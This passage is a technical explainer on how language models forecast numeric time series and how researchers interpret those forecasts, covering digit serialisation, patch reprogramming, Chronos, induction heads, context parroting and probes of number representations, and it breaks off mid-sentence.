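# Interpretability of Forecasts Made by Language Models on Numeric Data

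## How a language model comes to forecast numbers, and what explaining the forecast means

A time series is a sequence of measurements of one quantity at regular intervals, such as a room's temperature every minute or a shop's sales every week. Forecasting means estimating its future values from its known ones. The known values are called the context, and the number of future steps to forecast is called the horizon, usually written H. Forecasters long relied on statistical methods that fit each series separately, and later on neural networks trained on numerical records. Since the early 2020s, researchers have also used large language models, the networks behind chat assistants, which learn by predicting the next piece of a text. Interpretability is the field that tries to find out how such a network arrives at a particular number, which cannot be seen from its inputs and outputs alone.

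An invented building will do as an example. Its electricity demand over one day, hour by hour from midnight and in kilowatts, is

31, 29, 28, 27, 28, 32, 41, 55, 60, 59, 57, 56, 59, 58, 56, 57, 60, 67, 72, 71, 65, 54, 43, 35.

Demand bottoms out at three in the morning, climbs at breakfast time, peaks at 72 at six in the evening and then falls until midnight. The average is 50. The task is to forecast the next four hours, so H = 4, and the true values later turn out to be 32, 30, 28 and 28. Xu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, a survey, write a task of this kind as the estimation of a probability distribution

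$$\hat{p}(y_{T+1:T+H} \mid I_T),$$

where y is the series, T the last known step (here 24) and I_T everything known at that step. A forecaster may report the whole distribution, or reduce it to one number per hour, for instance the median. The reduced version is a point forecast.

### Inside a language model

A language model processes text as tokens, which are entries in a fixed vocabulary, typically words, parts of words, digits or punctuation marks. A program called a tokeniser cuts the text into these tokens. For every token in the vocabulary, the model stores a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers called the token's word embedding. The model replaces each input token with its embedding and passes the resulting sequence of vectors through a stack of layers, each of which computes a new vector for every token. Among models with public weights, the smallest GPT-2 has 12 layers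 and Llama-7B has 32. The vector for one token at one layer is called a hidden state.

Layers move information between tokens by attention. For each token a layer computes a query vector, a key vector and a value vector. It compares the token's query with the keys of the tokens it can draw on (in GPT-2 and Llama, the token itself and those before it) and takes a weighted average of their values, with more weight where query and key match better. With the vectors stacked into matrices Q, K and V, the operation is

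$$\text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V,$$

where d is the length of the key vectors and the softmax turns scores into positive weights that add up to one. After the last layer the model converts the final hidden state into a probability for each vocabulary token as the next one. A program draws a token from these probabilities, appends it to the text, and runs the model again.

Any information a model uses from the 24 readings has to pass through its hidden states to reach the output, which is why much interpretability work examines those states.

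### Three routes for the numbers

A language model's vocabulary has no entry for "35 kilowatts at eleven at night", so the readings must be put into a form the model can take as input. The most direct way is to write them as text. *Large Language Models Are Zero-Shot Time Series Forecasters* (Gruver, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) does this digit by digit, a method called digit serialisation, with OpenAI's GPT-3 and with Llama-2-70B. In the paper's format for GPT-3, the building's day begins "3 1 , 2 9 , 2 8", and the model continues the text with more digits. Gruver and colleagues draw many continuations, 20 for example, take the median at each step as the point forecast, and use the spread as a measure of uncertainty. They do not train the language model any further.

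Another method bypasses the tokeniser and cuts the series into patches, short runs of consecutive values that each count as one input unit. Six-hour patches divide the building's day into four, and the last patch is 72, 71, 65, 54, 43, 35. *Time-LLM* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes a system, built mainly on Llama-7B, in which a small trained layer turns each patch into a vector of the same length as a word embedding. The language model receives these vectors in place of words, after a written prompt that describes the data and the task. Its own parameters stay frozen. A second trained layer converts the resulting hidden states directly into the H forecast values, so the system produces no text. Training small layers around a frozen model is called reprogramming. In Time-LLM these layers hold fewer than 6.6 million parameters, about 0.2% of the total, but they are the only part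 that has learned from a series. They control both what enters the language model and how its hidden states are converted to kilowatts, so a hidden state may not mean the same thing here as it would in a sentence.

*Chronos* (Ansari, Stella and colleagues, 2024) presents a forecaster of the same name that uses the architecture of T5, a text model from Google. The forecaster has T5's arrangement of layers but not the parameter values T5 learned from text, because it was trained from scratch on about 890,000 series with some 84 billion observations. Two of the 4,096 tokens in its vocabulary mark padding and the end of a sequence, and the other 4,094 stand for bins of numerical values. To encode the building's day, Chronos divides every reading by the mean absolute value, 50, so that 35 becomes 0.70, and then replaces the result with the nearest of 4,094 evenly spaced points between −15 and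 15. Neighbouring points are about 0.37 kilowatts apart here, and 35 becomes token 2,143. The model then predicts further tokens, which are converted back to kilowatts by reversing these steps.

Ansari and colleagues also tried starting from T5's language-trained parameters instead of random ones, but the forecasts were no better and sometimes slightly worse. A later version, Chronos-Bolt, has no bins. According to *Preliminary Insights in Chronos Frequency Data Understanding and Reconstruction* (2026), it takes in patches and directly outputs several quantiles of the forecast distribution, 64 steps at a time. A result about "Chronos" may therefore not apply to both versions.

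| Route | Input to the network | Pretrained on language? | Part trained on series |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit serialisation (Gruver and colleagues) | Digits and separators as text tokens | Yes | None |
| Reprogramming with patches (Jin and colleagues) | A written prompt, then one vector per patch | Yes, then frozen | Small input and output layers |
| Chronos, 2024 version (Ansari and colleagues) | One bin token per value | No | The whole network |

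GPT4TS, which also works on patches, is a mixed case because it retrains a small share of GPT-2's own parameters on each dataset. The column on language matters most for what follows. Finding a readable representation of "upward trend" inside Chronos would be evidence about forecasting networks of this architecture. It cannot show that anything a model learned from text helps it to forecast, because the 2024 Chronos models learned nothing from text. Xu and colleagues make a similar distinction and count purely numerical networks only as baselines for language models.

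### Measuring the error, and the ETT data

For point forecasts the usual measures are the mean squared error and the mean absolute error. With true values y, forecasts ŷ and n steps,

$$\text{MSE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(y_i-\hat{y}_i)^2, \qquad \text{MAE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}|y_i-\hat{y}_i|.$$

Suppose a model forecasts 33, 30, 29 and 26 for the building. It is off by 1, 0, 1 and 2, so the MAE is 1 and the MSE is 1.5. A forecast that is exact for three hours and off by 4 in the other also has an MAE of 1, but its MSE is 4 because squaring gives large errors more weight.

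Neither measure takes account of how sure the forecaster was. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) does. It compares the forecast's cumulative distribution F, which gives for each value z the probability of an outcome no higher than z, with a step that jumps from 0 to 1 at the true value:

$$\text{CRPS}(F,y) = \int \left(F(z)-\mathbb{1}[z>y]\right)^2 dz.$$

The true value for the first hour is 32. One forecaster gives even odds to 30 and 34, another to 22 and 42. Both forecasts have a midpoint of 32, so the midpoint's absolute error is zero in each case. The CRPS is 1 for the narrow forecast and 5 for the wide one. If a forecast consists of a single value, the CRPS equals the absolute error. Gruver and colleagues note that the score is limited because it treats each hour separately and ignores correlations between hours.

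Interpretability research also uses these measures. A common experiment removes part of a model and records how much the error rises. Forecasts of 31 and 33 for the first hour have the same squared error, so removing a part can change a forecast without changing the MSE. Anyone explaining a particular forecast should therefore also compare the forecasts made before and after the removal.

Many of the experiments use a public benchmark called ETT (Electricity Transformer Temperature). Zhou, Zhang and colleagues collected the data over two years in two counties in China and described it in *Informer* (2020). Each row holds a transformer's oil temperature, which is the usual target, and six measurements of electrical load. The copy on Hugging Face has two files of 17,420 hourly rows each (ETTh1 and ETTh2) and two of 69,680 rows each at 15-minute intervals (ETTm1 and ETTm2), all covering July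 2016 to June 2018. Zhou and colleagues use twelve months for training, four for tuning and four for testing. Jin and colleagues give their model 512 past steps and have it forecast between 96 and 720 future steps, which is up to a month of hourly data.

Published ETT errors are usually in normalised units, so an MSE of 0.4 can't be read in degrees. On data scaled to unit variance, always predicting the mean would give an MSE of about 1 if the test months vary about as much as the training months. The load columns have strong daily and weekly cycles, so a label such as "daily cycle" would fit almost any stretch of them, and we learn little when it fits a particular one.

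### What counts as an explanation

Published work offers three kinds of explanation for a forecast like the model's 33, 30, 29 and 26. The first attaches words to the vectors that enter the language model. Jin and colleagues build these vectors from text prototypes, which are mixtures of word embeddings, and illustrate the prototypes with phrases like "steady down", which would suit the building's last patch. The second attaches labels such as "trend down" to features inside the network, as Mishra (2026) does in *Dissecting Chronos*. The third is a rationale that a model writes in ordinary prose, for example that demand falls at night because people are asleep. Gruver and colleagues list the possibility of asking the model for such an explanation as one of the attractions of their method.

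All of these answers could be true of the building but wrong about how the model made its forecast. Anyone could make the point about sleeping people without having seen the model. Words attached to an input vector describe only the input, not what the language model did with it.

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation plausible if it convinces people and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output. They argue that people cannot judge faithfulness, because anyone who understood the model well enough to do so would not need the explanation. Showing that users make better decisions with explanations does not establish faithfulness either. They imagine a system that highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. Its users would make better decisions because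 the nice-looking highlights would coincide with correct answers, but they would learn nothing true about the model's reasoning. Xu and colleagues warn that a written rationale can be coherent and still end in a conclusion that its own steps do not support.

How data are prepared for a model can be enough to rule out an explanation of its forecast. Chronos divides each series by its mean, so a building with exactly twice another's demand at every hour produces the same tokens. The network cannot be responding to high demand in kilowatts, because the absolute level is restored only when the output is multiplied by the mean.

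Designers can also build some faithfulness into a forecaster. In *Information Bottleneck Learning for Faithful Time Series Forecasting Explanations*, Zheng, Cheng and colleagues (2026) criticize researchers for judging interpretable forecasters mainly by their error and rarely checking the interpretation. Their own system, which is not a language model, subtracts a learned daily or weekly profile and passes only selected patches of the remainder to the layer that computes the forecast. For the building, it might pass on the last patch and block the other three, which could then affect the forecast only through the mean and spread of the whole day. Zheng and colleagues report low errors with 14–20% of the observations passed on. The user gets a list of the hours that mattered, with no concept attached to them. A language model has no such filter, and attention can carry any reading in the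 context forward to the forecast, so experiments are needed to test whether a label is faithful.

Many of those experiments depend on the difference between what a researcher can read out of a model and what the model uses. A probe is a small model trained to predict some quantity from hidden states. Suppose a probe recovers the building's evening peak, 72, from the hidden states of a model that received the readings as digits. The hidden states may just carry over the digits 7 and 2 from the input, while the forecast for midnight depends only on the last few hours. To find out, a researcher can alter the hidden state so that the probe's output drops to 60 (an intervention) or remove the information (an ablation), and see whether the forecast changes. What is readable and what is used can differ in practice. In Chronos-T5-Large, Mishra could label the largest share of features in the last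 encoder layer, but removing features did far more damage in a middle layer, at least on ETT data.

A labelling method can also fail because its labels don't depend on what the model learned in training. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) requires that a check be able to refute the explanation, and cites work from 2018 on methods whose output stays the same when the model's weights are randomised. Such methods explain nothing about the model. If the method still labelled the building's last patch "steady down" with random weights instead of the pretrained ones, the label would describe only the readings, perhaps correctly.

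Few explanations will pass every check on every input. Jacovi and Goldberg expect that researchers will probably never find strictly faithful explanations, and propose asking how faithful an explanation is, for which models and on which inputs. A label might be accurate for ordinary weekday evenings but wrong on a public holiday. It would still be of some use to a building manager who knew which days to distrust it.

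## Writing the series as digits and letting the model continue it

Gruver and colleagues call their digit method LLMTime. A short program converts the readings to text and the model's continuation back to kilowatts. The program's part in the forecast is easy to explain because anyone can read its code. The language model's part is harder to explain, but the leading proposal is that the model copies what followed similar stretches earlier in the series.

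### From readings to digits

The program first rescales the readings by dividing each one by a number chosen so that a set share of the results, α, lies below 1. A second variant subtracts an offset before dividing. With α = 0.9, one of the values Gruver and colleagues use for GPT-3, the divisor for the invented building is 66.4 kilowatts. The 28 kilowatts at two in the morning become 0.42, and the evening peak of 72 becomes 1.08. Dividing by the peak would have kept every value at or below 1. Gruver and colleagues avoid this because they want the context to include some numbers that gain a digit, so that the model can also forecast values higher than any in the context.

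Next the program cuts each value to a fixed number of decimals, two or three, and drops the decimal point, which is redundant because its position never changes. For GPT-3 it puts a space between digits and a comma between time steps. With two decimals, the night reading becomes "4 2" and the peak becomes "1 0 8".

The model then continues the string token by token. A setting called temperature sharpens or flattens the probabilities before each draw; for GPT-3 it is 0.7, which favours the likelier digits. The program then puts the decimal points back, multiplies by 66.4, and takes the median for each hour. On one benchmark collection, Gruver and colleagues hold back the last part of the known series and choose the scaling and number of decimals that give that part the highest likelihood. The method therefore involves some fitting to each series, although the model's weights never change.

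In 2023 this was enough to compete with purpose-built forecasters. LLMTime came first or second by MAE on each of three benchmark collections, which contain 29 datasets in total. GPT-3's training data might have included some of those datasets, so Gruver and colleagues added three series recorded after that data ended in September 2021: traffic in Istanbul, a share price and Turkey's electricity use. GPT-3 again matched or beat the other methods. It could not have memorized those values, so it must have based its forecasts on the context.

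### From digit probabilities to a density

A language model gives probabilities for digits, but forecasters usually compare methods by the density each assigns to the true value on a continuous scale. The conversion is short. The probability of a string of digits is the product of the probabilities of its digits, each given the ones before it. With n decimals, the string stands for every value in a bin of width 10⁻ⁿ. Gruver and colleagues spread the probability evenly over the bin, which amounts to dividing it by the width:

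$$p(x) = 10^{n}\prod_{i=1}^{m} P(d_i \mid d_1,\dots,d_{i-1},\text{context}),$$

where d₁ to d_m are the digits of the scaled value x.

Suppose that for some hour the model gives the digit 6 a probability of 0.5 and, after a 6, gives the digit 1 a probability of 0.3. The bin from 0.61 to 0.62 then has a mass of 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15. Its density is this mass divided by the bin's width, or 0.15 / 0.01 = 15. A density can exceed 1 because it is probability per unit. In kilowatts, the bin runs from about 40.5 to 41.2, and the density is 15 / 66.4, or about 0.23 per kilowatt.

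The example leaves out the comma. Strictly, the probability mass for 6.1 should include the probability that a comma follows "6 1", because a 5 there would make the number 6.15. *LLMs learn governing principles of dynamical systems* (Liu, Boullé and colleagues, 2024) avoids this by rescaling every series to lie between 1.50 and 8.50, where all numbers have the same number of digits. Tokens that are neither digits nor commas also receive some probability. A program with full access to the model can set that probability to zero and scale up the others. OpenAI's interface returned only the five most likely tokens at each step, so Gruver and colleagues had to approximate this correction for GPT-3.

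An explanation of such a forecast has to account for the order of the digits. The probabilities for the first digit form a coarse histogram, and each further digit divides one of its bins into ten. The values 0.59 and 0.60 are close, but both of their decimal digits differ. A forecast centred on 0.60 therefore puts probability on two separate branches, a 5 followed by a 9 and a 6 followed by a 0, and an explanation that covers only one branch misses half of the forecast. The branches also allow a forecast with two peaks. If half the continuations lie near 0.3 and half near 0.7, the median may fall at 0.5, a value the model would rarely write.

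### Tokenisers, scaling and noise

The product formula assumes one token per digit, but many tokenisers group digits together. GPT-3's tokeniser splits 42235630 into 422, 35 and 630, and changing a single digit can change all the splits, so two nearly equal readings may have no tokens in common. The same number may also correspond to several token sequences, and a program would have to add up the probabilities of all of them. LLMTime's format solves this for GPT-3 by putting spaces between digits, so that each digit is a separate token. Llama's tokeniser already separates digits, and adding spaces made Llama's forecasts worse.

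GPT-4 forecast worse than GPT-3 in these tests. Gruver and colleagues suspect both its tokeniser, which they could not easily make separate the digits, and the training on human ratings that turned the model into a chat assistant. In their Llama-2 results, the chat versions usually forecast worse than the base versions even though both use the same tokeniser, so chat training is probably part of the cause.

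Rescaling has a different drawback. Once 28 kilowatts have become "4 2", the text no longer contains a quantity that the model could have read about. In *Eliciting Numerical Predictive Distributions of LLMs Without Autoregression*, Piskorz, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026) train probes to estimate the model's next value before it writes a digit. They leave their series unscaled, arguing that scaling may keep the model from using what it knows about the quantity. LLMTime's basic format also omits the unit and any description of the data. The model could at most have recognised the pattern of a working day, so a rationale such as "offices of this size draw about 30 kilowatts at night" cannot be a faithful explanation of an LLMTime forecast.

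Small changes to the digits also affect forecast error. *Enhancing Zero-Shot Time Series Forecasting in Off-the-Shelf LLMs via Noise Injection* (2025) adds random noise to the series before LLMTime encodes it, and compares nine models on ETTh2, including GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-4B. At most noise levels, errors were somewhat lower than with the unaltered series. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GLM-4-Air did best at noise levels of about 0.001 to 0.005. Some models stayed stable as the noise grew, while others fluctuated noticeably. Choosing the best of several noise levels after seeing the errors makes noise look more helpful than it is, and all nine models date from 2025 or earlier. Still, if a model's error changes with the last decimals, an explanation that mentions only the broad shape of the series is incomplete.

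### Induction heads

Gruver and colleagues attribute LLMTime's success to language models' preference for simple and repetitive continuations, which usually makes generated text worse. After 4.2, 8.6, 1.0, 4.2, 8.6, a model inclined to repeat itself will write 1.0 without doing any arithmetic. Repetition is not enough to continue 0.2, 1.6, 3.0, 4.4, because the next value is new and the model has to add 1.4 to get it. GPT-3 could continue many such patterns one at a time but only sometimes when they were combined.

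This account describes behaviour. A candidate for the machinery underneath comes from Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*. Each layer of a language model runs several attention operations side by side, and each of them is called a head. An induction head is one that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and raises the probability of the token that came next. In the simplest case it depends on a second head in an earlier layer:

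1. The earlier head copies information about each token into the hidden state of the token after it. If A and B stand next to each other, B's hidden state now records that A came before it.
2. When A appears again, the induction head's query at A matches the key at B, and the head attends to B.
3. The head's output makes B more likely as the next token.

The rule works for any A and B, including pairs that never occurred in training, so it could work on the digits of an unfamiliar series.

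Writing numbers as digits makes them harder to copy, because attention heads must compare longer stretches of context. Gruver and colleagues' example, written with one decimal, is "4 2 , 8 6 , 1 0 , 4 2 , 8 6 ,", and the current token is the last comma. The digits after the four earlier commas are 8, 1, 4 and 8, so a head that matched only the comma would favour 8. The correct digit is 1, and to find it the model must match at least "6 ,".

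Later work found heads of this kind. In *A Circuit for Predicting Hierarchical Structure In-Context in Large Language Models*, Saanum, Demircan and colleagues (2025) arranged a few random tokens in several fixed orders and strung these chunks together. Token c might precede a in one chunk and b in another, so predicting the next token required identifying the current chunk. Qwen2.5 models with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters all learned to do this from the context. Setting the output of all induction heads to zero reduced the two smaller models to chance accuracy and made the largest much less accurate. Removing the same number of other heads did little harm.

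They also traced the context to a head in the 1.5-billion-parameter model that passes information from each token to the next. After they removed it, an induction head in the following layer still attended to tokens that had followed earlier occurrences of the current token, but almost always failed to distinguish which chunk they belonged to. This is causal evidence for a circuit that could tell the commas apart. However, the inputs were random vocabulary tokens, not a series of measurements.

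It is less clear how much of a model's copying goes through induction heads. Olsson and colleagues examined 34 models and ran more than 50,000 head ablations to test whether these heads account for most of a model's improvement at predicting later tokens from earlier ones. They rate their evidence as strong and causal for small attention-only models, but as medium and correlational for large models. Most language models, including GPT-2 and Llama, also have a multilayer perceptron (MLP) in each layer, which transforms each token's vector separately. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, notes that the mechanism becomes more complex in larger models with MLPs. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) tested eight small open models and found that removing the strongest induction head impaired copying, but removing the MLP in the same layer had at least as large an effect.

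How well a model copies also doesn't show which circuit it uses. The 1.7-billion-parameter models in *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) have an extra component built for copying. They copy random sequences better than ordinary models do, yet on 128-token sequences only 4 of their heads behave as induction heads, compared with 13 to 15 in the ordinary models.

Models may also copy in more than one way. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025) distinguishes heads that copy exact tokens from heads that copy meaning. With some of the exact-copying heads removed, a model asked to repeat a sentence paraphrased it. For numbers, 41 might count as a paraphrase of 42. If removing the exact-copying heads made a model write nearby values in place of the earlier ones, that would suggest it copies quantities as well as digits.

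### Context parroting

Zhang and Gilpin (2025), in *Context parroting*, turn copying into a complete forecasting method. They had noticed that Chronos often forecasts chaotic systems, in which tiny differences grow quickly, by repeating part of its context. Their algorithm takes the last D values, finds the earlier run of D values closest to them in Euclidean distance, and outputs the values that followed that run. If the forecast horizon is longer than the copied stretch, the algorithm repeats the stretch.

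With D = 2, the algorithm fails on the invented building. The day ends with 43, 35, and the closest earlier pair is 32, 41, at five and six in the morning. The algorithm therefore copies the morning rise and forecasts 55, 60, 59 and 57 for the night, when the true values are 32, 30, 28 and 28. A single day doesn't contain an earlier late evening to copy, but with two weeks of data the algorithm would find several.

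For their main test, Zhang and Gilpin simulated 135 chaotic systems, each from 20 random starting points, and had each forecaster predict 300 values from the preceding 512. Parroting had a lower average error than Chronos, Chronos-Bolt and four other neural forecasters trained on time series. On measured data from 28 coupled electronic circuits, its MAE over 50 steps was 0.083, against 0.111 for Chronos and 0.349 for Chronos-Bolt. On measured turbulence data, two other models, Moirai and Time-MoE, had slightly lower errors than parroting, but the differences were much smaller than the variation between runs.

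The evidence that Chronos copies is the visible match between parts of its forecasts and earlier parts of the context. This evidence doesn't extend to the newer Chronos-Bolt, which, like TimesFM and Time-MoE, tended to underestimate oscillations and drift towards the mean. The parroting algorithm's better results don't show that Chronos parrots, because if Chronos carried out exactly that algorithm, their errors would be equal. With short contexts Chronos forecast better than the algorithm, and Zhang and Gilpin suggest that Chronos continues the local trend in those cases.

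Zhang and Gilpin also propose that several induction heads together could produce parroting, and that this is why models trained on text can forecast at all. The proposal is plausible, since induction heads and parroting both find a match and copy what follows. But this similarity is the support for the link. The main comparison includes no text-trained model, and Zhang and Gilpin did not identify the heads responsible for parroting in Chronos.

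### Learning a rule or a distribution from the context

Liu and colleagues study LLaMA-13b, a model trained on text. They generate series from known rules, so they know the correct distribution of the next value, and compare it with the distribution they read from the model's digit probabilities. For three-digit numbers, reading the full distribution would take 100 runs of the model per time step, one for each combination of the first two digits. They avoid most of this work by reusing computations and refining only the likely bins.

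One test used random processes with four states, in which the next state depends only on the present one. Another used the logistic map, a simple model of population growth, with a little noise ε added at each step:

$$x_{t+1} = f(x_t+\varepsilon), \qquad f(x) = 3.9\,x(1-x).$$

Here the uncertainty of the next value depends on the current value. Near x = 0.5 the curve f is flat, so the noise hardly matters, while at x = 0.1 the slope is 3.12 and the noise roughly triples. LLaMA's forecasts reproduced both the average next value and this change in spread. In most of the systems, the error fell approximately as a power of the context length. The error curves resembled those of simple statistical learners, such as one that counts how often each state follows each other state.

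The title speaks of "governing principles", but copying could produce similar curves. Zhang and Gilpin found that parroting's one-step error also falls as a power law,

$$e \propto L^{-1/d},$$

where L is the context length and d the fractal dimension of the set of states that the system visits. The longer the context, the closer its best match. For d = 2, a context four times as long halves the error. The argument covers deterministic and slightly noisy systems, and Zhang and Gilpin leave strongly random ones, such as the four-state processes, to future work. Where it applies, an error that falls steadily with more context cannot tell us whether a model has found the rule or merely a better match.

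Liu, Boullé and colleagues (2024), in *Density estimation with LLMs*, remove the order from the data altogether. They prompt LLaMA-2 13B with up to 200 two-digit numbers drawn independently from one distribution, and ask what distribution the model expects for the next number. The model's answers resemble kernel density estimation, a classical method that spreads every observed value X_i over its neighbourhood:

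$$\hat{p}(x) = \frac{K_h(x-X_1)+K_h(x-X_2)+\dots+K_h(x-X_n)}{n}.$$

Here n is the number of observations. The kernel K_h is a curve with area one under it, and h sets its width. Suppose the observations are 40, 42 and 60. Exact copying gives 41 no probability. A flat kernel that reaches 5 units to each side gives 41 a density of 2/3 × 1/10, or about 0.067, because two of the three observations are within 5 units of it.

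Liu and colleagues fitted the kernel width and shape that best reproduced LLaMA's distribution, and the match was close. The fitted width shrank faster with more data than it would under the standard rule, and the kernel had a sharper peak and longer tails than a bell curve. They describe the model as having only two parameters, but they refit both at every context length, so a run of 200 numbers allows up to 400 fitted values. The fit is still informative, because the same procedure could not reproduce another classical method, a histogram that starts with one imaginary observation in each bin.

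From this they propose a "dispersive induction head", which would raise the probability of similar values as well as exact repeats, but they have not located one in LLaMA. *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (2026) makes the idea more credible by proving that a two-layer induction circuit can softly weight partial matches of context, a smoothed form of counting what came next. But partial matches between strings are not the same as closeness between numbers. For example, 41 and 42 share their first digit, while the equally close 39 and 40 share no digits.

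The experiments with LLaMA on numeric series measure only the model's outputs, and the experiments that remove induction heads use text or random tokens. None of them removes these heads from a text-trained model while it continues a numeric series, so copying by induction heads is still a hypothesis about how LLMTime produces its forecasts.

### What a copying explanation would predict

The hypothesis has the advantage that one can test it on a single forecast. Take a load that repeats every four hours:

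20, 35, 60, 45, 20, 35, 60, 45, 20, 35.

If the model forecasts 60 for the next hour, a copying explanation would be "The forecast is 60 because 60 followed 20, 35 four hours ago." This explanation identifies the copied segment, so we can test it by editing that segment. If we change the second 60 to 80, leave everything else alone, and run the model again, the forecast should become 80. Other ways of producing the original 60 would lead to different results.

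| How the model arrives at its forecast | Next hour, original series | Next hour, after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Copies what followed the latest match | 60 | 80 |
| Copies what followed the earliest match | 60 | 60 |
| Copies from both matches with equal weight | 60 | 60 or 80, with even odds |
| Averages what followed the two matches | 60 | 70 |

Context parroting with D = 2 could give either of the first two results, because both matches are exact and the published algorithm doesn't specify how to break a tie. The median of 20 continuations might be 70 in both of the last two rows, but only the averaging model would actually write 70, so the whole distribution is worth inspecting.

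An increase to 80 would still not be enough to show that the model copied the peak. In *Llama See, Llama Do*, Niu, Yuan and colleagues (2025) found that GPT-2 XL and several Llama models raise the probability of any token that has already appeared in the prompt, even if the token is random and irrelevant and there is no matching prefix. They call this contextual entrainment. They tested it on text, but it could affect digits as well. The edited series contains an 8, while the original had none, so entrainment would make 8 somewhat more likely as the first digit of every forecast hour, whereas copying would make it more likely only at the hour of the peak.

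A further edit, which keeps the 80 but changes the 35 just before it to 52, separates the two more sharply. The latest exact match for 20, 35 is now in the first cycle, where 60 follows. If the model copies what followed the match, its forecast should return to 60. Under entrainment, the 8 should keep its advantage, because the 80 is still in the context and just as recent.

The scaling must stay fixed when a reading is edited. Changing 60 to 80 raises the mean of the ten readings from 37.5 to 39.5. Chronos divides by that mean, so the other nine scaled inputs would shrink by about 5%, and the edit would change all ten inputs instead of one. LLMTime has the same problem if it recalculates its divisor after the edit.

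These tests measure behaviour, so a model that passed them might still copy by some means other than induction heads. To check, a researcher could find the heads that attend to the 80 just before the model writes its forecast and set their output to zero. If the forecast then dropped back to 60, but stayed at 80 when the same number of other heads were removed, that would be circuit evidence on a numeric series, for that model and that kind of input.

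## How language models represent the size of a number

A model can continue 20, 35, 60, 45 by exact copying if it only recognises digits, but it needs some internal measure of size to average 60 and 80 or to treat 41 as close to 42. Researchers have searched the hidden states of open models for such a measure and have described it in four ways: as a direction that tracks the value, a circle for each decimal digit, a set of waves, and a logarithmic scale. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in their search methods.

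### A direction that tracks the value

Zhu, Dai and Sui (2024), in *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly*, gave LLaMA-2-7B, LLaMA-2-13B and Mistral-7B addition questions with numbers of two to ten digits. For each layer they trained a linear probe, which multiplies every coordinate of the hidden state h by a weight, sums the results and adds a constant:

$$\log_2 x \approx w\cdot h + c.$$

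The target is the logarithm because the numbers span such a wide range. "Linearly" in the title therefore means that the logarithm of the value is a linear function of the hidden state. Moving a fixed distance along w multiplies the number by a fixed factor, so 10 and 20 lie farther apart than 510 and 520.

The probes' estimates correlated strongly with the true values at every layer, and more complex probes did no better. But fewer than half of the estimates came within 1% of the true number. That standard is strict on a logarithmic scale, where an error of 0.1 changes the invented building's evening peak from 72 to 77. In the first layer of LLaMA-2-7B, the estimates mainly reflected how many digits a number had. They were most accurate in the middle layers.

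To test whether Mistral-7B uses this direction, Zhu and colleagues shifted its hidden states along the direction of the probe for the sum. When they did so in layers 14 to 19, the model gave a larger answer in 73% of cases. They counted an increase of any size as a success. In one example, the answer to 2936 + 3519 rose from 6455 to 12515.

Another experiment by Zhu and colleagues suggests that Mistral uses individual digits when it adds. Mistral normally answers 5678 + 1234 with 6912. They replaced its hidden state at the 7 with the one from the same position in a run where the first number was 9999. A probe can read the value of the digits so far, 999, from the replacement state, but the answer rose by only 20, to 6932, as if only the 7 had become a 9.

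### One circle per decimal digit

Levy and Geva (2024), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, began with the mistakes models make. When Llama 3 8B added between four and eight numbers, about 80% of its wrong answers had a single wrong digit, often not the last one. A model that worked with slightly noisy sizes would mostly miss by one or two. Levy and Geva propose that the hidden state places each digit t on a circle of its own:

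$$\text{circle}(t) = \left(\cos\frac{2\pi t}{10},\ \sin\frac{2\pi t}{10}\right).$$

Each step from one digit to the next is a turn of 36 degrees.

| Digit | Angle | Point on the circle |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 288° | (0.309, −0.951) |
| 9 | 324° | (0.809, −0.588) |
| 0 | 0° | (1, 0) |

The digits wrap around like those on a mileage counter, so 9 is 0.618 from both 8 and 0, while 8 and 0 are 1.176 apart. Dividing the angle of the probe's output in degrees by 36 and rounding the result gives the digit. For example, an output of (0.7, −0.6) has an angle of about 319 degrees, which gives 8.9 and rounds to 9.

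Levy and Geva trained a probe for each digit position on 1,800 numbers and tested it on 200 others. From the third layer on, the probes got every digit right for an average of 91% of the numbers in Llama 3 8B and 92% in Mistral 7B. Accuracy stayed below 20% in most other number bases, and a probe that used a single circle for the whole number failed more than 99% of the time. The Llama 3 result is more surprising because its tokeniser has one token for each number up to 999, so the model does not receive the digits separately.

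Levy and Geva then reversed a digit's position on its circle, which should shift the digit by 5, so that 7 becomes 2. Given "375 + 0 =", a model with a reversed tens digit should answer 325. Llama 3 8B gave exactly the intended answer for 10% of the numbers when they reversed the tens digit, and for 15% when they reversed the units or hundreds digit. About half of the answers were close, for instance with the right digit changed but off by one. A similar intervention along a linear probe's direction produced the intended answer less than 1% of the time. The circles therefore affect the output, but the model probably represents the number in other ways too. Levy and Geva also multiplied the reversed component by 19, the largest factor at which the model still answered with a number, so the altered states were far from ordinary ones.

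### Waves with several periods

In *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers*, Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues (2025) studied word embeddings, before any layer has processed them, in models from the Llama 3, Phi 4 and OLMo 2 families. These models all have one token for each number from 0 to 999. The researchers' probe compares an embedding with sine and cosine waves of many frequencies. It identified numbers left out of its training data with near-perfect accuracy in most models, and beat both a linear and a log-linear probe. Its accuracy was zero on random vectors and on embeddings shuffled among the numbers.

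OLMo 2 32B is an exception. Its embeddings hardly show the wave pattern, yet it makes errors in only 0.05% of additions, so a model can evidently add well without that pattern.

A wave with a period of 10 is the same as a circle for the units digit, since both return to their starting point after ten numbers. For the tens digit, a digit circle stays at the same angle from 30 to 39 and then jumps by 36 degrees at 40, whereas a wave with a period of 100 turns by 3.6 degrees with every unit. A probe could read most tens digits correctly from either representation.

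Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, combine waves with a straight line. They model the hidden state of a number a as

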